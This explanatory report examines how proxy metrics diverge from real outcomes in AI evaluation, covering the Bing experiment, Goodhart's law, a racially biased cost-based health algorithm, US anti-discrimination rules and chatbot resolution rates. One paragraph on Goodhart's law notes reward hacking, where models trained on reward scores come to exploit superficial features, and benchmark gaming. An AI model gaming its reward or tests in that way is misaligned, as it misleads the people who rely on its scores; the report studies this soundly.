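# Outcome measures and the harms that metrics hide in the evaluation of AI systems

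## Measures, outcomes and harms: the basic ideas

Companies, hospitals and public bodies usually judge their AI systems by figures that are easy to collect, such as the share of exam questions a chatbot answers correctly or the share of customer queries it closes without help from staff. The effects on people are harder to record. A patient may get worse weeks after a prediction, and a customer who gives up on a chatbot may never tell anyone. Researchers who study outcome measures ask how closely the easily collected figures track what happens to people, and which methods of measurement reveal any difference.

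*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. Microsoft tracked Bing's progress by its share of all searches and by its revenue. The bug looked like a success on both counts, since queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. A manager who saw only those two figures would have kept the bug. Queries rose because people who could not find what they wanted had to search again, and revenue rose because the advertisements looked more useful beside bad results, so users clicked on them more.

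Microsoft needed to know whether people found what they were looking for. Social scientists call this a *construct*, meaning something one wants to know about but cannot read directly from data. A *proxy measure* is a quantity that someone records in place of the construct because it is available, as queries per user stood in for the usefulness of the search engine. An *outcome* is what happened to the person, such as recovery, death, money lost or a problem solved. A *harm* is an outcome that leaves a person worse off than they would have been without the system or with a sound one. Bing's users suffered a mild harm in this sense, since a working search engine would have saved them some time. By the same definition, a death that follows a missed computer alarm counts as a harm from the system only if a sound alarm, or no computer at all, would have led to something better.

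An *instrument* is the means of collecting a measure, such as a log, a survey, a review of medical charts or a complaint form. The *denominator* is the set of cases over which a rate is calculated, and it is often missing from published figures. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of an "11% hallucination rate", where a hallucination is a false statement that a language model generates as if it were fact. People who publish such a figure rarely say what the 11% is a share of, or which users and conditions it applies to.

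### Construct validity

How well a measure captures its construct is a question of construct validity, an idea that psychology, education and political science developed long before computing took it up. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity that engineers put in its place. Their simplest illustration is height. Each recorded height is the true height plus an error:

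recorded value = true value + error

Random error makes a measure unreliable, meaning that repeated measurements disagree. Errors in ruler measurements are mostly random, so the average of many readings comes close to the truth. Systematic error makes a measure invalid. On dating websites, for example, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, and adding more profiles would not remove the distortion. Systematic error is harder to notice than unreliability because a measure can give the same wrong answer every year. Unreliability shows up when scores disagree, as when one New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results.

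Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. Several amount to practical checks, such as whether a measure covers everything relevant in the construct, whether it predicts other things that ought to go with the construct, and whether it agrees with other measures of the same construct. However, two tools that both count arrests as crimes will tend to agree with each other, and their agreement is no evidence that either one measures crime. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, are more hopeful about comparing proxies, and count it in favour of an evaluation if its conclusions hold up across several of them. The two positions are compatible if the proxies go wrong for different reasons.

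Liu and colleagues call the general problem proxy-construct mismatch. They separate constructs that nobody can observe, such as all the crime people commit, from constructs that are possible but expensive to measure, such as a patient's health. Better data collection can remedy the mismatch for health, but for crime, evaluators can only test how far their conclusions depend on assumptions about the missing part. They also point out that institutions collect most of their data for administration. A hospital keeps billing records to send bills, so an engineer who uses them as a proxy is not necessarily making a naive mistake.

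### Five ways a proxy separates from the outcome

The recorded label may be skewed for some groups. A *label* is the value that developers train a predictive model to predict. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so a group that the police arrest more readily will look more criminal for the same conduct. (Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need has a similar weakness, because people with poor access to care run up smaller bills.)

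People harmed by a decision can also drop out of the data. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, so when it refuses a good borrower, no error is recorded. Liu and colleagues discuss this as the problem of selective labels. They cite research in which tests on approved applicants misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants.

Badly timed measurements can mislead. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system totalled a claimant's wages over monthly periods counted from the date of the claim, so two monthly salaries, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could fall into one period and make the claimant look twice as well paid. The Bing experiment measured results before annoyed users had time to switch to a competitor. Kohavi and colleagues recommended tracking sessions per user, since satisfied people come back, and using queries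 per session only with care, because a fall can mean that people found their answer quickly or that they gave up.

An average can hide what happens to a subgroup. Liu and colleagues recount that when ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, they found overall accuracy close to the figure its maker had reported. But the errors were uneven. Black defendants whom the tool misjudged were more likely to have been scored too high, which would push a judge towards harsher terms.

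Finally, people may optimize the system for the proxy itself. This problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once the authorities used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar general form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks. A test score is informative as long as it tracks the underlying ability, and this link weakens when developers train on data that include the test questions, publish only their favourable results or tune a model to its raters' preferences.

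This can happen without anyone cheating. The measured score is the true goal plus a discrepancy, much like the recorded height above. Whoever picks the system with the highest score selects partly for a high goal and partly for a large discrepancy, and the extremes matter more as the search gets harder. According to a mathematical result in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if very large discrepancies are common enough relative to very large gains in the goal, further selection on the score becomes useless (the weak form of the law) or makes the true goal worse (the strong form). Something similar happens when developers train language models using a reward score built from human ratings or automatic checks. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a high reward goes along with real quality early in training, but superficial features later come to dominate the score.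 A proxy that passed every validity check before optimization began may therefore fail afterwards, so the checks need repeating.

### Measurement designs

A measurement design specifies whom to measure, when, and against what comparison. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or cases with known answers on which developers score a model, usually before release. In a *retrospective validation*, evaluators run a model over old records and compare its predictions with what the records show happened next. An *A/B test* splits the users of a product at random between two versions and compares the figures that the company logs for each. In a *randomized trial*, researchers assign people, or sometimes whole clinics, at random to have the system or not, and then follow both groups to an outcome they chose in advance. Liu and colleagues note that such trials count as the strongest evidence of cause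 and effect but are expensive and sometimes ethically fraught. Random assignment does not correct a bad measure. The Bing experiment fairly compared two groups of users, but its headline figures still favored the worse version.

Other designs follow a system in ordinary use. *Usage logs* record what people type and click on a very large scale, but nothing after they leave. *Surveys* collect answers directly from people, but only from those who respond. In an *audit sample*, experts re-examine randomly selected cases, whether or not anyone complained. An organization receives *complaints and incident reports* only when someone chooses or is required to send them, which is called passive reporting.

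### Reading accuracy figures

Evaluations of medical models rely heavily on four figures, and an invented example shows how they relate. A hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a certain disease, and the model gives each patient a high, medium or low risk score.

| Risk score | Have the disease | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Medium | 8 | 285 | 293 |
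| Low | 2 | 570 | 572 |
| All patients | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose the hospital raises an alarm for every high score. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Most alarms are false, even at this sensitivity and specificity, because patients without the disease outnumber those with it by nineteen to one. The model wrongly flags only 10% of them, but that is 95 people, compared with the 40 true cases it flags.

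The fourth figure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The 50 sick and 950 healthy patients in the table form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher score in 38,760 pairs, and the scores are tied in another 7,220, with each tie counting as half. That gives 42,370 out of 47,500, or 0.89, which many developers would consider a good result.

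The AUROC describes how well the model ranks patients. It does not depend on how common the disease is or on the score that triggers an alarm, but a nurse's workload depends on both. If the hospital also flags medium scores, it catches 48 of the 50 sick patients but raises 428 alarms, 380 of them false, and the AUROC is still 0.89. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm, because an unnecessary operation does more harm than an unnecessary second blood test.

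A model with a good AUROC can itself cause harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical clinic that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but these tumours respond best to radiation, so the clinic withholds radiotherapy from the patients most likely to respond to it.

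In an invented example, a clinic has 500 patients with slow-growing tumours and 500 with fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 350 of the slow group and 200 of the fast group are alive after six months. Under the new policy, the slow group does as well as before, but the fast group loses the benefit of radiotherapy and only 100 survive, so a hundred more people die. The AUROC of the model's survival predictions nevertheless rises from 0.65 to 0.75, because survival now differs more between the two groups. If the clinic had previously treated nobody, a rise in the AUROC under the same policy would have accompanied a benefit, so the rise can't be interpreted without knowing what care patients received before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or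 no one, but their simulations produced harmful cases without extreme treatment effects.

### What current evaluations measure

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures from 257 computing papers that claimed to assess whether AI systems live up to ethical principles. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest covered seven other principles, including non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm. About 57% of the measures assessed the model, 43% its output, and 25% the interaction between the output and its user (a measure could fall into more than one category). Many of the measures detect what safety engineers call a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. For example, an unequal rate of loan approvals is a hazard, and the harm is what happens to a person who does not get the loan.

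*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews in which most safety evaluations graded single responses to prompts written by researchers. Such tests can find toxic or illegal content in a chatbot's replies. They are poorly suited to detecting whether someone becomes dependent on a chatbot, or relies on a sympathetic one and puts off seeing a professional, because each reply may look harmless on its own. Even a test that detects manipulative wording does not show whether the wording changed anyone's decision.

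Rismani and colleagues searched mainly computing venues and finished collecting papers in February 2024, so their count is weak evidence about clinical trials in medical journals or about newer work. Schwartz and Waters still described much the same gap in 2026, but they had a reason to stress it because they were presenting their own forum for real-world testing as the remedy.

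## Predicted cost as a stand-in for medical need

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes for people with complicated medical needs. Nurses help coordinate each patient's treatment, and patients get extra primary care appointments, in the hope of preventing emergencies. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the largest commercial tools of this type. It cites industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

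The tool used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict the patient's total medical spending the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but the developers left out race. Hospitals then treated the predicted cost as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

Sicker people generally cost more to treat, and hospitals hoped that the programmes would save money. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer explained that many data sets include costs and that these figures need no cleaning. The rest of the industry took a similar approach. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it scored them on how accurately they predicted cost.

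The researchers worked with a large academic hospital that used the tool. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it sent their doctor background from their medical records and asked whether the programme would help them. The sample covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. All had insurance, about 71% from commercial insurers and the rest from Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. A lack of insurance therefore cannot explain any difference between the groups.

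Companies usually keep such algorithms secret, so outsiders have to guess at the cause of any disparity they find. Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the scores and the definition of the label, and they could link each score to the same patient's bills, diagnoses and laboratory results for the year the tool was meant to predict. They had no contact with the manufacturer until after the analysis was finished.

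### Equal costs, unequal health

A score is *calibrated* across two groups if people with the same score turn out, on average, to have the same result in both. With R for the score, Y for the result and E for the average, the condition is:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

An auditor who applies this test has to choose the outcome Y. When the researchers used next year's cost, the tool did well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, a difference of about 3%. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059, a difference of about 4%. A company that checked only whether its cost predictions were accurate for both races would have found little cause for concern.

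The result changed when the outcome measured was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Black patients were also sicker than White patients with the same score elsewhere in the range.

Comparing only average scores and costs would not have revealed that the tool underestimated Black patients' medical need. The average Black patient's score was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient's at the 50th, and Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540), so the tool could appear to favour Black patients slightly. But Black patients had 1.90 active conditions on average, compared with 1.20 for White patients, so their scores should have been considerably higher.

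The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on enrolment. They replaced a White patient above the automatic threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the exchange until the next two candidates were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure measures the size of the disparity, and a hospital should not expect a better algorithm to reach it. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which an algorithm would have to predict. It also only replaced White patients with Black patients, so an equally sick White patient just below the threshold never got a place.

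### How correct predictions produce the gap

A tool can predict every cost correctly and still select the wrong people. Suppose care for group A costs $2,000 a year for each chronic condition, and care for group B costs $1,600 because its members have more trouble getting appointments. If a hospital enrols everyone whose predicted cost is at least $8,000, patients in group B need five chronic conditions to qualify, one more than patients in group A.

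| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,600 |

Members of group A qualify with four conditions, but members of group B need five. If each group has 100 patients in each row of the table, the two groups are equally sick, yet the hospital enrols 300 people from group A and 200 from group B.

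The tool is calibrated for cost but not for health. Everyone with a score of $8,000 goes on to cost $8,000, but at that score people in group A have four conditions each and people in group B have five. More data or a more powerful model would not help, because the cost predictions are already exact. If a group's care costs 20% less at the same level of illness, its members have to be 25% sicker to reach the same score (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

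A less accurate model would be fairer here. Suppose the software uses only a patient's number of conditions and predicts the average cost for the two groups, $1,800 per condition. Patients in both groups now qualify with five conditions, at a score of $9,000. The score is calibrated on health but not on cost, because patients who score $9,000 cost $10,000 in group A and $8,000 in group B. An auditor who tested only cost would reject this model and keep the first. No score can be calibrated on both health and cost as long as the groups differ in cost per condition.

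The hospital's data fit this explanation. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, or $1,144 less when the researchers held the specific illnesses constant. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if some of them were getting care late.

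Obermeyer and colleagues offer several reasons for the lower spending, although their data do not show how much each contributes. Poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave work or children for an appointment. Some patients distrust doctors, and some doctors treat Black patients differently. The researchers emphasize an experiment in Oakland, California, in which Black patients took up more recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

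### Training on a different label

The researchers call the problem *label choice bias*, which arises when developers train a model on a recorded value that differs systematically from what they want to know. To see how much the choice of label mattered, they trained three new models on the hospital's data. The models had the same inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained each model on a random two thirds of the data and tested it on the rest.

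The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. The middle columns show these patients' share of all costs and active conditions in the test data.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
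| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models look similar by the usual measures of prediction, but the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles between the first and the last. The model trained on chronic conditions captures about a quarter less of total spending, which matters if the hospital wants to find the most expensive patients. But it captures almost as much of the avoidable costs (18.2% against 18.7%), which come from the emergencies and hospital stays these programmes are supposed to prevent.

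After finishing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new label, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and kept the rest of the system as it was. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions:

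(48,772 − 7,758) ÷ 48,772 = 84%

This is the source of the widely repeated claim of an 84% reduction in bias. Much of that improvement is to be expected, because the calculation measures bias in chronic conditions and the new index was partly a prediction of health. The figure also comes from a test on existing records. When the paper appeared, the researchers still hoped to build the improvements into a future version of the product, and they had no results from patients a hospital had selected using the new index.

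The researchers also checked whether doctors had corrected the scores, since the hospital asked them about everyone above the 55th percentile. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had taken the patients with the worst predicted health. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with redressing a small part of the bias. That may overstate the doctors' effect, because the researchers' own test shows that the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be chance (P = 0.83).

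### Whether diagnoses measure illness

The study's main measure of health is also flawed, because it counts a chronic condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People with poor access to care have fewer diagnoses as well as lower medical bills. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) names underdiagnosis as a common source of bias in medical data. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that a recorded diagnosis may reflect a clinician's judgement or a shortage of resources instead of standard criteria.

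This objection mostly supports the finding. If some Black patients had illnesses that no doctor had recorded, the true gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions for Black patients against 3.8 for White patients. The recorded gap would be too wide only if doctors recorded more conditions in Black patients than in equally sick White patients. That is possible, since Black patients in the sample went to emergency departments nearly twice as often, but they also made fewer outpatient visits.

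The researchers also compared biomarkers, which are physical measurements that indicate how severe a disease is. At the same risk score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The study did not count deaths, but the researchers extrapolated from earlier trials and long-term studies that differences of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. These measurements do not depend on a doctor's opinion, so generous diagnosis of Black patients cannot explain the differences.

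Access to care still affects the blood results, because the hospital had them only for patients who came in and whose doctors ordered the test. If Black patients were tested only when they were visibly ill, the comparison would exaggerate the gap. Blood pressure is less affected because staff take it at most visits, and it also showed a gap.

A survey that tests all its participants can detect illness that doctors have not diagnosed. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues used an American health survey that tests participants' blood for diabetes and asks whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them with it. Using a sample of 18,000 people, they trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They then compared its predictions with a fuller label that also counted people whose blood test revealed diabetes.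 The model underestimated the risk in every group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though race was among its inputs.

That result covers one disease, but it is some evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues did not overstate how sick Black patients were. A hospital that adopts their remedy and replaces cost with a count of diagnoses, however, will probably still rank some undiagnosed patients too low, and more of those patients will be Black than under a fair ranking.

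### Who benefits from the programme

The hospital wanted to enrol the patients whom the programme would help most, but neither cost nor illness measures how much a patient would benefit. To find that out, the hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid this difficult task by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. If that assumption holds, they can choose whom to enrol by predicting need alone.

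The sickest patients will not always benefit most from extra care. An extra nurse may change little for someone with seven advanced illnesses who already sees specialists every week. Someone with two conditions who keeps running out of insulin may avoid a hospital stay because a nurse phones regularly. Similarly, in the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a correct forecast of who will do badly does not identify who will respond to treatment. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the wider problem, sometimes called *omitted payoffs bias*, as a model's failure to reflect everything its users care about.

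The evidence on these programmes gives some reason to prefer avoidable cost as a label. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes do not reduce overall spending, and they increase the cost of primary care and help at home. They work mainly by preventing sudden declines in health that lead to hospital stays. But a stay that the data count as avoidable may happen whatever the nurses do, so avoidable cost is also only a proxy for benefit.

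The study shows that the hospital's scores gave healthier patients priority over sicker ones. It does not show whether the sicker patients ended up worse off, because it did not measure what the programme would have done for them. The researchers cite evidence that such programmes improve patients' outcomes, so some harm is likely, but nobody has measured it for this group. A hospital could estimate it by comparing how many patients just above and just below the automatic threshold, the 97th percentile, later need emergency care. These two groups are almost the same, though the comparison would have to allow for patients who enrol through their doctors.

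### Research and practice since 2019

Other researchers soon found the same kind of bias outside this hospital, in care management models trained on a survey that represents the whole American population (*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, 2019). Standard techniques for correcting unfair predictions reduced the bias considerably.

Researchers have disagreed somewhat about how much a model's inputs matter. Obermeyer and other researchers later wrote the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for organizations, which Manski quotes in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). The guide advises looking at what a model predicts and not at the variables it uses, because a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs.

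Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, showed that the choice of inputs can still reduce or worsen the bias. They trained two models to predict cost, using the artificial data that the 2019 researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used 150 inputs, including demographic details and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. For every programme size they tried, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

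The same effect occurred in the invented example, where the fairer software used only the number of conditions a patient had. Past spending helps a model predict future spending partly because it reflects who has trouble getting care. A hospital with no good measure of health could therefore select patients better by removing past costs from the inputs. But artificial data only approximate the original records, so the result needs to be confirmed on real patients.

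Some newer work tries to detect a biased label before anyone builds the full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method called AEquity on the three labels from the 2019 study and reports that 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased label. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a simpler safeguard, a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes.

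Developers still predict cost. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* presents a later model for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Its developers checked the cost predictions for bias by comparing predicted with observed costs for each racial and ethnic group, which is essentially the test that the 2019 algorithm passed. They also noted that patterns of health care use may lead a model to underestimate the risk for minorities. Predicting cost is reasonable for purposes such as setting an insurer's budget, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the same score to decide who gets care.

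Evidence about commercial products is weaker. As recently as 2024, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues wrote that developers often design these tools to predict spending, but their paper did not survey the market. Obermeyer and colleagues never named the algorithm or its maker, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the company carried out the planned changes. When Scientific American asked eight large health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, all declined to comment.

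### The federal rule on decision support tools

American law now covers tools of this kind, at least on paper. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule under that section in the Federal Register. According to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, Section 92.210 of the rule bars hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools".

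The term includes both automated and non-automated methods, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, and Fierce Healthcare reported in 2024 that the rule extends to risk prediction and resource allocation. A score used to decide who gets extra nursing care seems to qualify. Organizations had to comply by May 1, 2025.

Besides the general ban, the rule requires organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or another protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. This requirement is poorly suited to catching label choice bias. The 2019 algorithm used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it, but race was not an input, and identifying the tool would not have revealed the racial gap. A hospital might not identify a similar tool that used only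 diagnoses and past bills. The general ban would still apply to that tool, but the hospital would have less reason to check it for discrimination.

Enforcement is also poorly suited to the problem because the department's Office for Civil Rights opens most of its investigations after a complaint, which a person normally has to file within 180 days. A patient whose score falls just below a threshold is unlikely to know that the score exists or that healthier people qualified. The office can begin a review without a complaint, for example after a news report, and it can demand the relevant records. In 2025 the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* warned that new policy priorities, a reorganization of the department and the removal of online guidance had made its enforcement plans less clear.

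In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity, but Section 92.210 remains in force. The department did not list it among the void provisions in the Federal Register (2026) and confirmed that the rest of the rule still applies.

A change to the rules under a related law may matter more. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and HHS regulations had long applied it to *disparate impact*, meaning practices that disadvantage one racial group even if nobody intends it. On July 23, 2026, HHS announced in *HHS Restores Title VI's Promise of Equal Protection for All* that it was ending this form of liability. It argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and encouraged organizations to make decisions by race to avoid liability. HHS will still consider statistical disparities,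 but only as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination.

LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers for older people, noted that the change is limited to Title VI, so it does not alter the wording of Section 92.210. However, Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and it is now doubtful that the department would act on a gap like the one in the 2019 study. The developers had excluded race from the inputs, and nothing in the study suggests that they meant to disadvantage Black patients. The department's concern about sorting patients by race does not apply to the remedy, since a hospital can replace cost with a measure of health without giving the software anyone's race. But a hospital that uses the cost label now faces less legal pressure to replace it.

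## Resolution rates in automated customer service

Businesses that use chatbots for customer service want to know whether the chatbot solved the customer's problem. But the record of the conversation ends when the customer closes the window, so many businesses instead judge a chatbot by its *resolution rate*, the share of conversations that the software counts as solved without help from a person.

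Some software companies also charge by this count. Intercom, which sells customer service software to businesses, charges $0.99 each time its chatbot Fin resolves a conversation. It publishes detailed rules on what qualifies as a resolution, so outsiders can see which customers the count includes.

### How Intercom counts a resolution

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for Intercom's clients, describes two types of resolution. In a *confirmed resolution*, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks" or "That helped". In an *assumed resolution*, the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. The client pays the same for both. Intercom calls these billable events "outcomes", although it infers them from the conversation and does not check what happened to the customer afterwards.

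Sher acknowledges the main weakness of this method. If a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and simply leaves, Intercom counts an assumed resolution and charges for it.

Several rules limit what Intercom counts as a resolution. Fin has to give an actual answer, so a reply to "hello" does not qualify. If Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never responds, Intercom records the conversation as abandoned and charges nothing. It also charges nothing when Fin detects frustration and transfers the customer to staff, and Sher suggests that clients add rules to trigger such transfers. If a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period.

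These safeguards depend on what the customer does within a single conversation. Under the published wording, a resolution still counts if the customer phones the next day or opens a new chat. Intercom's own sales material sets a stricter standard. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for businesses comparing chatbots, argues that a conversation was not truly resolved if the customer contacts support again about the same issue within 24 hours.

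Confirmed resolutions are better evidence than silence, but people also type "Ok thanks" to end a conversation politely, or because they believe an answer that later turns out to be wrong.

Some clients have Fin collect information before it transfers a customer to a person. If a customer asks for a person and then does not reply when Fin requests the information, Sher writes, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This seems to conflict with a promise on the same page that clients do not pay when a customer explicitly asks for a human agent.

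In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's user forum, the client bosbeest (2025) reviewed the 40 support tickets that Fin had been involved in over four weeks. Fin had marked 16 of them as resolved, a rate of 40%. After reading the conversations, bosbeest judged that Fin had not solved the problem in 9 of the 16. Counting only the other 7 gives a rate of 17.5% (the post says 12.5%, apparently a slip).

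Sixteen conversations are too few to estimate how often Fin's label is right. Even if they were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of correct labels would run from about 20% to 70%. The reviewer was also an unhappy client, and nobody else rated the conversations. Still, one person reading a few dozen transcripts found grounds for doubt that Fin's own reports could not have provided.

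The dispute was partly about conversations that staff had joined. Intercom had told clients at an event that month that a conversation would no longer count as a resolution if an employee replied after Fin. After the post appeared, Intercom replied on the forum that the statement was a mistake and that such a conversation still counts unless the customer asks for more help. As bosbeest pointed out, an employee would have little reason to write to the customer in the same chat if the problem were already solved.

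### Deflection, containment and resolution

Older measures are cruder. A *deflection rate* is the share of queries that never reach staff, so someone who opens a help article, finds nothing useful and closes the page counts as deflected. A *containment rate* is the share of chatbot conversations that end without a transfer to a person. Both measure how much work the business has avoided, without separating customers who got an answer from those who gave up.

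Vendors define "resolution" differently. According to Fin's guide, some have AI software read each conversation and judge whether the chatbot understood the question and answered it correctly. Others count a resolution only when the chatbot completes an action, such as a refund, or when the customer confirms that the issue is resolved. A vendor that reports an 83% resolution rate may therefore provide worse service than one that reports 70%.

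Intercom's guide, written to sell Fin, warns buyers about a conflict of interest when a vendor bills for conversations that its own AI grades. The guide names no competitor whose definition of a resolution a reader could check. The warning is sound, but Intercom also decides by its own rules which conversations its clients pay for.

The guide claims an average resolution rate of 76% across 12,000 clients, up from 23% when Fin was launched. It does not say how much of the 76% consists of customers who left without replying. Clients can find this in Fin's standard report, which lists confirmed and assumed rates separately (Sher, *Fin AI Agent reporting*). A buyer would need to ask for both rates to interpret the average.

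A resolution rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of conversations the AI handles. Fin takes part in 99% of conversations at the software company Lightspeed and resolves 65–72%. A business that sent Fin only the easier half of its conversations could report the same rate while Fin resolved only about a third of the total.

Some problems are also much easier for a chatbot than others. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* cites older research by Gartner, a business research firm, in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. If a business receives equal numbers of each, its chatbot's overall resolution rate is 37.5%. If returns and cancellations grow to 90% of conversations, the rate rises to 53.9%, although the chatbot has not improved at either task. Newer chatbots may do better on both, but the mix of questions will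 still affect their overall rates.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop's chatbot has 1,000 conversations. In 300 of them the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 400 the customer leaves silently after an answer, and in 300 the customer asks for more help and reaches a member of staff. Another 500 people read a help article and never open the chat.

| Definition | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
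| Confirmed resolutions only | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Confirmed, among customers who gave a sign either way | 300 of 600 | 50% |
| Confirmed and assumed resolutions | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Containment | 700 of 1,000 | 70% |
| Deflection, including the article readers | 1,200 of 1,500 | 80% |

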